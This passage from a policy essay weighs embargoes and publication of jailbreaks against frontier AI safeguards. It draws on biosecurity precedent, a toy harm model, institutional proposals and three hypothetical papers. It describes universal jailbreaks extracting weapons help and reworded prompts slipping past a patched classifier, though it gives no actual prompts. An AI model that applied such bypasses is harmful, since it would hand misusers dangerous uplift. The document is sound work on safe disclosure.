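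The best evidence of rediscovery comes from people who maintain open-source software. In April 2026 Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates vulnerability reports for several large projects, asked a security mailing list whether embargoes still made sense. He was "sorely tempted" to assume that other people could easily find any flaw that a researcher had found with AI (Stanley 2026, in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*). Lang (2026) replied in the same discussion that Red Hat was already receiving reports of the same flaw from independent groups before the embargo ended. The Linux developer Willy Tarreau wrote there that embargoes "now play against security" because users stay exposed while maintainers wait (Tarreau 2026).

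Linux developers then changed their rules. Under the *Security bugs* page of the Linux kernel documentation, anyone who finds a bug with AI should treat it as public, because several researchers often report such bugs on the same day, but should keep the code that triggers it private. The maintainers were also overwhelmed by reports, which according to TechSpot rose from two or three a week to between five and ten a day in two years.

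Other projects were more cautious. ISC still writes fixes in private for BIND, software that helps computers find internet addresses, but it now releases the tests that reproduce a flaw when it announces the flaw, because AI can mostly find those tests anyway (*Prepare for more frequent BIND security updates*, 2026). In *Brace for Upgrades* (Špaček, Lexis and colleagues, 2026), maintainers of BIND and similar programs warned of independent rediscovery of flaws. They also said that fewer than 10% of the reports about BIND were valid, so even a large number of reports may contain few usable attacks.

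Some of Stanley's colleagues defended embargoes, arguing that AI services are slow and expensive and that somebody can find any flaw with enough time and money. They have a point about cost, but duplicate reports within the embargo period are direct evidence that people spend the money. None of the maintainers said what share of flaws had duplicate reports, a figure needed to decide on an embargo.

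Nobody has published that number for jailbreaks either. It is probably lower for well-defended hosted models, because a person searching for a jailbreak has to send requests to the developer, while anyone can scan open-source code unnoticed. By the end of AISI's work with OpenAI in 2025, finding a universal attack on the full system set off many monitoring warnings and would probably have led to a ban. Developers can search without that risk, and OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of processor time looking for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6.

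### Who controls the research and who wants silence

Governments can influence pathogen research through grants, laboratory licences and university committees, but almost none of these apply to someone testing safeguards through a chatbot account. The developer has more power than any government agency over the most thorough tests, because it decides who gets special access. For example, OpenAI gave AISI models with some protections removed and unreleased versions of its safeguards, and switched off the system that would have banned the testers.

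This makes good testing possible but makes outside testers depend on the company they are testing. FAR.AI tests models before release for many developers, but Gleave reports that companies dispute how severe its findings are, decide for themselves when to update their safeguards and do not promise to act.

The developer also gains the most from silence. Biologists who withhold a paper give up credit, although secrecy sometimes helps them keep rivals away, as it may have with the botulinum toxin. A jailbreak embarrasses the company selling the model and may expose it to lawsuits. In April 2026 OpenAI testified for a bill to limit liability for mass harm traceable to frontier AI, though it later retreated from that position.

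Some researchers want attention, and Anthropic has warned that a malicious one might sell a jailbreak if no legitimate programme pays well. Biologists mostly left publication decisions to authors and editors. A similar arrangement would work badly for jailbreaks if it left the decision to a developer and a jailbreaker, since both may benefit from the wrong decision.

### A simple model of an embargo

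A small model of when an embargo is worthwhile can include some of these differences. The model is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Harm can be in any unit, as long as the unit is the same throughout.

- *a* is the monthly harm once a method is public and unfixed.
- *b* is the monthly harm from rediscovery or leaks while it is private.
- *g* is the monthly cost of keeping defenders uninformed.
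- *F1* is the number of months to a fix after immediate publication.
- *F2* is the number of months to a fix under an embargo.

Suppose that all harm ends with the fix. Immediate publication then costs *a* × *F1*, and an embargo costs (*b* + *g*) × *F2*. The embargo is better when:

(*b* + *g*) × *F2* < *a* × *F1*

If *a* = 10, *b* = 1, *g* = 1, *F1* = 1 and *F2* = 3, public pressure gets the flaw fixed in one month instead of three, but each month of publicity does five times as much harm as a month of secrecy. The embargo causes less harm in total, 6 units compared with 10 for publication. If rediscovery becomes more common and *b* rises to 5, the embargo causes 18 units of harm and publication is better.

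| Case | Publish immediately | Keep private | Less harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fix available, *b* = 1 | 10 × 1 = 10 | (1 + 1) × 3 = 6 | Embargo |
| Fix available, *b* = 5 | 10 × 1 = 10 | (5 + 1) × 3 = 18 | Publish |
| No fix, *b* = 1 | 10 a month | 2 a month | Withhold |
| No fix, *b* = 5 | 10 a month | 6 a month | Withhold |

Even when rediscovery is more common, publishing immediately is not always best. In the second case, an embargo would still be better if the developer produced a fix in less than about 50 days. A shorter deadline may lead the developer to do so. Anthropic and Project Zero therefore have good reason to shorten their deadlines for software flaws before abandoning them.

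The gap between *F1* and *F2* is plausible for software. Arora and colleagues found that publication made a patch nearly two and a half times as likely at any given moment. If that chance stays constant, vendors take about two and a half times as long, on average, to patch a flaw that is reported privately. Nobody has made a similar estimate for jailbreaks.

The assumption that harm ends with the fix is less realistic, because variants of a jailbreak may keep working. Suppose these variants cause harm *r* every month after the fix, whether the researcher published early or late. The comparison becomes (*b* + *g* − *r*) × *F2* against (*a* − *r*) × *F1*. With *r* = 1 and the first set of numbers, the two sides are 3 and 9, so an incomplete fix alone is not a reason to skip the embargo.

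When no fix exists, publication can't speed one up. The choice then depends on how *b* + *g* compares with *a*, which is why the same rate of rediscovery favours publication in the second row and secrecy in the fourth. Dangerous pathogen methods fall into this category. Much of the H5N1 dispute was about *g*, which neither side could measure. Flu experts thought secrecy would seriously hamper surveillance, and the dissenters on the NSABB doubted it.

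An open-weight model that people have already downloaded has no fix either, but publication may still be the better choice. If anyone can easily strip out the model's refusals, a new jailbreak adds little harm, and most of that harm will happen without a paper. With *a* = 2, *b* = 1.5 and *g* = 1, the monthly loss is 2.5 under secrecy and 2 under publication. Publication cannot repair the model, but it can warn governments and companies that use it.

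For hosted models, the strength of the safeguards matters most. A jailbreak of a model that resisted $14,000 worth of attacks could save a misuser a lot of work, and few others are likely to find it soon. That means a high *a* and a low *b*, so an embargo is well worthwhile. When $58 worth of attacks is enough to break the safeguards, *b* may be close to *a*, in which case secrecy protects hardly anyone.

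The choice is more complicated when a developer ignores emailed reports. With *a* = 10, *b* = 8 and *g* = 1, publication causes 10 units of harm if it forces a fix within a month, while waiting three months causes 27. But if the developer ignores the publicity too, neither choice leads to a fix, and secrecy is slightly better, with 9 units of harm a month against 10. The researcher's decision therefore depends mostly on how they expect the developer to react to publication.

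In the model, publication is also all or nothing. The Linux rule instead makes the bug public but keeps the code that triggers it private, which lowers both *a* and most of *g*. The same division could work for jailbreaks, but only while AI agents can't rebuild an attack from its description.

### A jailbreak is only as dangerous as its model

The strongest argument against the comparison with biology is that a jailbreak is not dangerous by itself. A recipe for a deadlier virus is dangerous wherever somebody has the skill to follow it, but a jailbreak only removes a restriction, so it is harmless if the model has no dangerous capabilities. A hosted model can also go offline, as Fable 5 did after a US government order, and the jailbreak then no longer works on it.

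For several years this was a good reason to doubt that jailbreak papers needed nearly as much scrutiny as bird flu research. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed the evidence that AI increased biological risk, found the studies immature and often speculative, and concluded that the models of the time posed no immediate risk.

Models have since become much more capable. UK AISI asked non-experts to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible one were 4.7 times higher for those who used frontier models than for those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). UK AISI also reports that novices succeeded at difficult laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. The link between use and success is weaker evidence, because more determined people may have asked more questions.

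Developers have changed how they treat their own models. In July 2025 OpenAI classed ChatGPT Agent as high risk for biological misuse, but told Fortune this was a precaution and that it had no definitive evidence the model could help a novice cause severe harm. By May 2026 the company had applied its "High capability" label for biology and chemistry to an Instant model for the first time, according to its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026).

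A universal jailbreak of such a model therefore also poses a biological risk. AISI's universal jailbreaks extracted prohibited information almost as accurately as a similar model without safeguards would have provided it. Biologists knew which virus they were writing about, but a paper with a working jailbreak could give readers access to weapons help that the researchers never asked for and may not be able to recognise.

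A jailbreak can be fixed in the AI model and still cause harm in biology, because patching it does not take back pathogen instructions that someone has already obtained. But not every jailbreak paper is equivalent to the H5N1 papers. Making a weapon takes much more than writing a feasible protocol, and a jailbreak for cyberattacks may not unlock any biological information.

Assessing the harm may also take more than asking the jailbroken model a few questions. The Frontier Model Forum warned in 2026 that AI agents combined with specialised biological tools may have abilities that testing either one alone would not reveal. A jailbreak that produces only textbook answers in a chat window could be considerably more dangerous when the model can run those tools.

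## A review process for attacks on frontier safeguards

Judging how dangerous a jailbreak is takes time, special access to models, and people who understand weapons as well as AI. As of late 2026, no organisation is responsible for doing this before a jailbreak paper is published. Several groups have proposed ways to fill this gap, mostly since the Fable 5 shutdown.

### Barton-Cooper and Gleave's two stages

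Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to change their own programmes now, and an independent clearinghouse to take over much of the work later. They ask developers for four immediate measures:

- NDAs that cover only full prompts and harmful outputs. Researchers could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period, and could tell governments and other affected developers.
- A published rubric for severity, detailed enough for a biosecurity or cybersecurity expert to tell whether a finding qualifies.
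- Reporting programmes that stay open all year and cover both weapons and cyberattacks, instead of opening for a month or two to test one product.
- Regular exchange of jailbreak data and defences between companies.

Developers could do all this without a new institution or law. But they would still be grading reports about their own products, so Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that an independent expert hear appeals. A company could overrule the expert only with its leaders' approval, and it would include every such case in its published statistics.

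The clearinghouse would accept reports from users and outside researchers year-round, after verifying their identities. It would grade each jailbreak on a scale that all the frontier developers helped write, and ask outside specialists to check whether answers that look dangerous are dangerous. It would then tell every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under an embargo that leaves reasonable time for a fix. Afterwards, it would pay the researcher a bounty from money the developers contributed and help them publish with credit. It would also publish figures on how frequent and severe jailbreaks are and how long each model took to fix.

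The plan is modeled on CERT/CC, which can publish a software flaw on schedule even if the vendor doesn't cooperate. The new clearinghouse would be less independent, since the companies it graded would pay for its bounties and help write its rubric. It needs their expertise, but additional funders from outside the industry would make it easier to give one of them a bad grade. No company wants to be the only one with published failures, so Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask each developer to signal that it will adopt a shared severity scale if its competitors do.

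### The CNAS plan for a government process

CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) gives the central role to the US government. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, wrote it while Fable 5 was still offline. Hayum wants CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) to meet developers every month to track whether attackers or defenders are ahead. The two agencies would also run a permanent process for reported jailbreaks. Their staff would reproduce the attack, try variants, and test it on other companies' models before judging its severity on four axes:

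- Universality is whether the jailbreak works for one prompt, for many in one subject, or across several subjects.
- Depth is whether it works for a single answer, a longer conversation, or an extended task that the model carries out on its own.
- Unlocks means how dangerous the resulting help is, compared with what people could already get.
- Diffusion is how many people can obtain or reproduce the technique.

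Depending on the result, the response could be a patch, identity checks for users, or an end to public access. The government could also protect likely targets, for example by strengthening computer systems against the kind of attack the model had made easier.

Testing variants and other models would have settled much of the argument over Fable 5. Depth, or how long a jailbreak keeps working during a task, is also a useful measure, and Anthropic's severity scale lacks it. An attacker can have the model carry out a long autonomous task if the jailbreak lasts throughout, but must do most of the work themselves if it fails after a single answer.

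The plan is weakest on publication. Officials would "authorize public disclosure", but CNAS sets them no deadline and gives researchers no way to appeal. The NSA also gathers foreign intelligence, so it might want to use a working jailbreak itself. A compulsory version of this process could also bring ordinary jailbreak papers under export control, the same problem the Congressional Research Service saw in mandatory reviews of biology papers.

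### Proposals from industry and biosecurity, and one benchmark

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns against building one system for three jobs: sharing information to prevent harm, reporting incidents to authorities after something has gone wrong, and responding to incidents as they happen. If sharing a jailbreak with competitors could trigger a legal duty to report an incident, companies would share less.

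In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's six members (Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed a sharing agreement that lets recipients use what they learn only for safety and security. According to the Forum's *Progress Update*, the members have since exchanged repositories of jailbreaks. SpaceXAI isn't a member, and it never properly answered Barton-Cooper's report of a universal jailbreak.

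*Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, calls for independent evaluators to get meaningful access to models, and for liability protection for developers that submit to testing and address the risks it reveals. A similar offer could make companies more willing to answer jailbreak reports, if fear of lawsuits is stopping them. A company that receives a report and does nothing should lose the protection. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also name Guidelight among the organisations whose proposals overlap with theirs.

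MLCommons, a consortium that runs AI benchmarks, tested known jailbreak techniques on eight open-weight models in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026). The models gave unsafe answers about 11% of the time to ordinary harmful prompts and about 19% of the time under attack. MLCommons published each model's overall results but withheld the prompts, the code and the names of the attacks. It keeps the full evidence for authorised auditors, and one member organisation has reviewed how the attacks were implemented.

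Because a published result can't be taken back, Maple and colleagues judged each item by its worst realistic harm rather than its typical harm. They considered how severe, widespread and reversible the harm would be, whether the content had any lawful use, and whether attackers were limited more by information or by materials. This test is sensible for weapons that could kill thousands of people, but if reviewers applied it to every jailbreak, they could find a reason to withhold almost anything.

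Some of the results stayed private because they were not accurate enough. Child-safety experts had advised that publishing each model's results on child sexual exploitation would help organisations that respond to it, but MLCommons decided to wait until it could report margins of error that included mistakes by its AI graders, which tended to label safe answers unsafe. A reviewer of jailbreak papers would have the same difficulty with automated grading, and should have people check the answers that determine the reviewer's decision.

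### Which attacks need review

None of these proposals covers the whole path from discovery to publication. The process below combines them and fills the gaps with steps inferred from biology and software security.

| Step | What happens | Origin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | Authors answer a few factual questions when an attack first works | Inference from US pathogen policy and conference rules |
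| Notice | Affected developers and government bodies hear at the same time | Barton-Cooper and Gleave |
| Assessment | An independent body repeats the attack and tries it on other models | Barton-Cooper and Gleave for independence, CNAS for the tests |
| Decision | The assessor advises separately on each part of the paper | Inference from the NSABB's advice to authors |
| Embargo | Developers get 30 days, or up to 90 with extensions | Barton-Cooper and Gleave for a limited embargo; the lengths are inferred |
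| Restricted access | Approved researchers repeat the attack | Maple and colleagues for benchmarks; extended here to papers |
| Appeal | An independent expert reconsiders the case | Barton-Cooper and Gleave for severity grades; extended here to publication |
| Statistics | The assessor publishes repair times and its own decisions | Barton-Cooper and Gleave for repair times; the rest is inferred |

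Authors would refer an attack for review if it meets two conditions. It must work on a frontier model that people can use now, or on an open-weight model of similar ability. It must also either bypass safeguards on more than one subject or have produced help with weapons or computer intrusion. A technique that works across subjects needs review even if the authors asked only harmless questions, because it might also unlock help with weapons.

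An author can answer these questions without training in misuse, just as biologists could apply the US list of 15 agents. But that list did not include mousepox or horsepox, so these questions are about what the attack does rather than which technique it uses.

Novelty would be a poor trigger for review, because a paper with no new ideas can still expose a serious weakness. *AI Security Leaderboard* worked from a taxonomy of more than 60 common jailbreaks and still found numerous universal jailbreaks in two leading models.

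Authors should answer the questions when the attack first works. In 2025, the USENIX Security Symposium told its authors to do this with software flaws. Authors who wait until they submit a paper may already have announced the result, as Fouchier had in Malta.

Small teams would fill in a short form like FLARE-AI's, because doing the analysis themselves would be a burden, and the assessor would do any further testing. The assessor should acknowledge a report within 72 hours and clear harmless papers within a week. *Policy Pulse* lists similar time limits of 24 hours, 72 hours and 14 days for reporting vulnerabilities and incidents under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. Those reporting duties took effect on September 11, 2026.

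### Telling every affected developer

Authors rarely know which models an attack affects, because they have tested only the ones they could afford. The assessor can test the attack on the rest. The assessor would need accounts that developers promise not to suspend, as in the safe harbour proposals, because repeated testing would otherwise look like misuse.

Simultaneous notice is fairer than letting the author choose whom to tell first, and it prevents one company from advertising a rival's weakness while quietly fixing its own. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming (2025)* describes automating this by having organisations subscribe to tags. Meta could receive every report tagged with its Llama 3.3 model, and a government agency could receive every report about cybersecurity. This would work well for short warnings, but full prompts should go only to developers that can use them to write a fix.

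Attacks could leak from the assessor, which would be an obvious target for criminals and foreign intelligence services if it stored every unfixed universal jailbreak. It could reduce the damage from a break-in by holding weapons-related outputs separately from the prompts that produced them, logging each person who opens a file, and deleting prompts it no longer needs. Alexanian and colleagues report a precedent from DNA screening, where a consortium of software makers based its data-sharing agreements on standard cybersecurity practices. These steps would lower the risk but not remove it. When only the author knows a technique, the danger of a leak has to be weighed against the benefit of independent testing, and the assessor might do better to test the technique on the author's own computer.

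### Who should assess the paper

Five kinds of organisation could do the assessment, and each has a serious weakness.

| Reviewer | Expertise | Speed | Conflicts of interest | Legal power | Reach over independent researchers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | Best on its own safeguards | Days, if it answers | Severe: sales, reputation and liability | Contracts and account bans | Anyone who uses its hosted models |
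| Conference or journal | Good on methods, weak on weapons | Months | Mild: it wants strong papers | Can only refuse a paper | Only people who submit |
| Author's institution | Uneven | Weeks | It shares the credit for the paper | Employment rules and grant conditions | None |
| Government institute | Strong, with access to secret intelligence | Days in an urgent case | Political pressure and intelligence interests | The most, though this varies by country | Weak abroad |
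| Independent clearinghouse | It would have to hire or borrow experts | Unknown | Depends on who pays | None without contracts or a new law | Anyone who wants its credit, money or protection |

The developer has to be involved because only it can repair a hosted model, but it should not decide how serious the flaw is or when the public hears about it. According to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* (2025), flaw reports commonly either reach the developer by private email and disappear, or get posted on social media to shame the company. If an assessor has its own copy of the report and its own deadline, the report is much less likely to disappear.

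Universities are the weakest candidates, although US pathogen policy made them the first reviewers. Few have anyone who can judge both a jailbreak and a weapons protocol, and many jailbreakers do not work at a university. A university could still help its own staff decide what to disclose. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation RAND, offers a toolkit for institutions making such decisions about biology.

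A government institute is the best available assessor for now. The UK's AISI already finds and reproduces jailbreaks in frontier models, and governments can check whether an answer about a pathogen is accurate without asking the public. But officials may face pressure to please a minister or protect a national company, and researchers in other countries have little reason to trust them.

An independent clearinghouse seems better in the long run, mainly because researchers in any country could use it and no single developer or government would control it. In biology, the NSABB depended on the NIH. *Envisioning an Independent Bioresponsibility Authority* (Snyder, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) proposes an independent authority for the life sciences in the United States.

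Independence does not guarantee that the important companies will take part. In August 2026 the Linux Foundation asked for comments on the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a confidential channel for reporting AI security incidents. The alliance behind it had more than 120 member organisations, according to SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Alliance Drafts SAFE Guidelines for Sharing AI Incident Data*. Cybersecurity Dive reports that members would have to meet deadlines, such as notifying customers within 72 hours. But SiliconANGLE (2026) noted that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined. A jailbreak clearinghouse without those three would be of little use, so governments may have to make participation a condition of selling models to public bodies.

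It would therefore be best for the clearinghouse to test and grade the attack, a government institute to check any weapons material, and the developer to write the fix. Conferences would ask for proof that each qualifying paper had been through the review. Until a clearinghouse exists, AISI or a similar institute could test and grade attacks.

Some researchers will see this as censorship. A body that can delay a paper can also suppress it, and a review that every major conference demands is hardly voluntary. Conferences should therefore require authors to go through the process and explain their response to the advice, but should not require them to follow it. The NSABB's advice was never binding either, and *Science* and *Nature* still followed most of it. Some authors may ignore the advice and try to publish something dangerous, but the programme committee can still reject the paper.

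Other authors will skip the process and post their attack online. Sharma and colleagues consider existing measures for flagging dual-use biology papers largely ineffective for preprints, and report that fewer than 25 countries have formal oversight of such research. No clearinghouse for attacks will reach everyone either. But many people who post are not trying to defy the process. Longpre and colleagues found that many AI researchers did not know about existing reporting channels, particularly those at OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page has invited anyone to submit universal jailbreaks for biological threats, yet Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote in 2026 that researchers outside the bounties had nowhere safe to send them. A single well-known address that offers money, credit and protection from lawsuits should persuade many of these people to report their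 attacks. If an attack is already online, the assessor can still warn every developer the same day.

### Decisions and deadlines

The assessor would give the authors one of four recommendations:

- Publish everything immediately.
- Publish everything after an embargo.
- Publish the findings after an embargo, but restrict the prompts and code.
- Publish a warning immediately and restrict the method.

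Working instructions for a weapon would stay restricted in every case. Nobody could keep the existence of a bypass secret after the embargo ended. All four options must be ready before the first paper arrives. In the bird flu dispute, restricted access was not ready in time.

The choice depends on more than an attack's severity. Maple and colleagues would also consider whether the attack transfers to other models and whether anyone can patch it. A short embargo suits a severe jailbreak that is easy to fix, while a milder one that nobody can fix might call for permanent restrictions on the code.

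The assessor should also score diffusion twice, once for the present and once as if the paper were public. A technique already circulating on forums gets nearly the same score both times, so publishing it does little extra harm. The second score will be much higher for a technique that only the authors know. The difference roughly measures the harm that publication would add, which a single severity score does not show.

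An embargo of 30 days from the first usable report is a reasonable starting point for hosted models, and matches Anthropic's planned deadline for serious software flaws. A developer that needs longer would have to show the assessor what it had tried, and the assessor could then extend the embargo to 90 days in total, the period Longpre's safe harbour proposal would usually allow. The assessor should end the embargo early if the attack leaks or another researcher reports it independently, because secrecy then protects fewer people.

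A fixed deadline works less well when the developer does nothing, because publishing the prompts would then endanger the public. On day 30 the assessor could instead name the model, announce that it has an unfixed universal jailbreak, and state how often the jailbreak works. Customers and governments could then put pressure on the company without learning the method. The announcement might attract attackers, particularly if the model's safeguards are so weak that attackers could quickly find a jailbreak themselves. But people are probably already attacking such a model, and its customers have no other way to find out about the jailbreak.

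### Replication, appeals and published figures

Someone still needs to check a restricted paper. The botulinum toxin case showed the problem with letting an author decide which rivals can do this. The assessor should choose who checks the paper, using rules like those of IBBIS, which gives rejected applicants its reasons. Approved researchers could run the attack on a secure computer without taking copies of the prompts. Maple and colleagues also suggest time-stamped submissions, which would prove who found an attack first and remove one reason to rush publication.

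Authors and developers should both be able to appeal, for example if an author thinks the delay is too long or a developer thinks the severity grade is too high. The expert who hears the appeal should have no financial tie to either side and should not publish competing attacks, since that would create a conflict of interest like the one Osterholm complained about at the NSABB. The embargo period would keep running during an appeal, so a developer could not delay publication by appealing.

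Barton-Cooper and Gleave's figures on repair times would make it hard for a company to hide bad news. Their proposed count of jailbreaks per model needs more care, because a popular model attracts more testers and so may have more reported jailbreaks than a weaker model that nobody examined. Repair time is a fairer comparison, provided the assessor also reports whether variants of the jailbreak still worked after the fix.

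Unlike the biology journals, the assessor should also publish figures on its own work, including how many papers it delayed, how many it asked authors to change, and how many appeals succeeded. Each year it could have someone read a random sample of papers that authors did not refer. If several should have been referred, the trigger for referral is too weak.

A central body would also learn how often two people report the same jailbreak during an embargo. That figure is needed to decide how long embargoes should last, and it is currently missing. If a third of embargoed jailbreaks were reported again within a month, a 30-day embargo would be too long. The Frontier Model Forum's warning about legal duties applies here, because companies may withhold information if regulators can use every entry against them. Publishing annual totals for each model, without details of individual reports, seems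 a fair compromise.

### Three invented papers

These cases are hypothetical, and so are all their numbers.

| Paper | Decision | Delay | What the public learns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A narrow bypass that adds nothing to public tools | Publish everything | 6 days | The method, prompts and results |
| A fixable universal jailbreak of one hosted model | Publish after an embargo, with prompts and code restricted | 45 days | The developer's name, the general method, success rates and repair time |
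| A method that transfers to open-weight models and has no fix | Publish a warning and restrict the method | 14 days for the warning | Which downloaded models are affected, how often the method works and what it unlocks |

In the first case, two master's students bypass a hosted model's safeguards and get it to find a software flaw. A free scanner finds the same flaw in seconds. The students fill in the form because the attack involves computer intrusion. The assessor confirms the scanner's result, then tries the technique on ten flaws that public tools miss, and it fails on all of them.

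Those ten tests matter more than the comparison with the scanner because they show whether the technique works on harder problems. Outsiders never learned whether the Fable 5 bypass did. If the technique had found even two of the ten flaws, the students would have faced an embargo. As it is, the jailbreak scores zero for capability gain on Anthropic's scale, and the students can publish the following Sunday. The developer gets a copy but has no say in the decision.

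The second paper, from a university group, describes a technique that gets one company's model to answer blocked requests about chemistry, biology and hacking. It works in 80 of 100 attempts. The assessor finds that it does not work on six other models, and sends the full prompts only to the affected company. On day 24 the company installs a new classifier. The original prompts now fail every time, but a reworded version still works in 12 of 100 attempts. The assessor extends the embargo by 15 days, and by day 43 the success rate has fallen to 1 in 100.

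Whether a 1% success rate is low enough depends on how many attempts an attacker gets. If attempts are independent and the company bans an account after ten, the chance of at least one success before the ban is 1 − 0.88¹⁰, or about 72%, at the earlier rate of 12%. At the later rate of 1%, it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%, but an attacker who could make 100 attempts without a ban would still have a 63% chance. The second repair is therefore worth waiting for, but it works well only if the company also monitors accounts and makes it hard to open new ones.

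The paper appears on day 45. It describes the weakness in general terms and reports both rounds of repairs, so readers can see that the first fix was incomplete. Approved researchers can test the prompts in the secure environment. The prompts become public once they and their known variants have failed on every current model for six months, but the answers about chemical and biological weapons are never released.

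The third paper, from a small non-profit, describes a method that defeats the safeguards of four open-weight models. Thousands of people have already downloaded the models, so the developers cannot fix every copy. The assessor first asks whether the method adds anything, because people can already remove the refusals from most open-weight models. It adds nothing for three of the four. No public method had defeated the fourth model's safeguards, and without them the model gives accurate help with part of a biological weapons protocol.

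A long embargo would be pointless because there is no fix to wait for, and withholding the warning would leave companies and governments relying on a safeguard that doesn't work. The assessor gives the fourth model's developer and the site that hosts it two weeks to check the findings and prepare. The non-profit then publishes a warning with success rates but no outline of the method. An outline would be safe enough in many papers, but AI agents can now rebuild some published jailbreaks from their descriptions, and nobody could block this one if it were rebuilt.

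The developer can use the full report to build a safer successor, for example by removing dangerous material from the training data. The site can stop offering the old version, though existing copies will remain. The government can protect likely targets, as CNAS recommends when a jailbreak unlocks a dangerous ability. For a biological weapon, that might mean screening DNA orders more strictly.

The non-profit loses most of the readers for its best work. In return, it gets a time-stamped record, a bounty, and the right to have the restriction reconsidered every six months. If a public method starts to work on the fourth model, or open models without safeguards become equally capable, restricting the paper will no longer protect anyone and the non-profit can publish it. If neither happens, the method could stay restricted for years, a much heavier restriction than software researchers have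 normally accepted.
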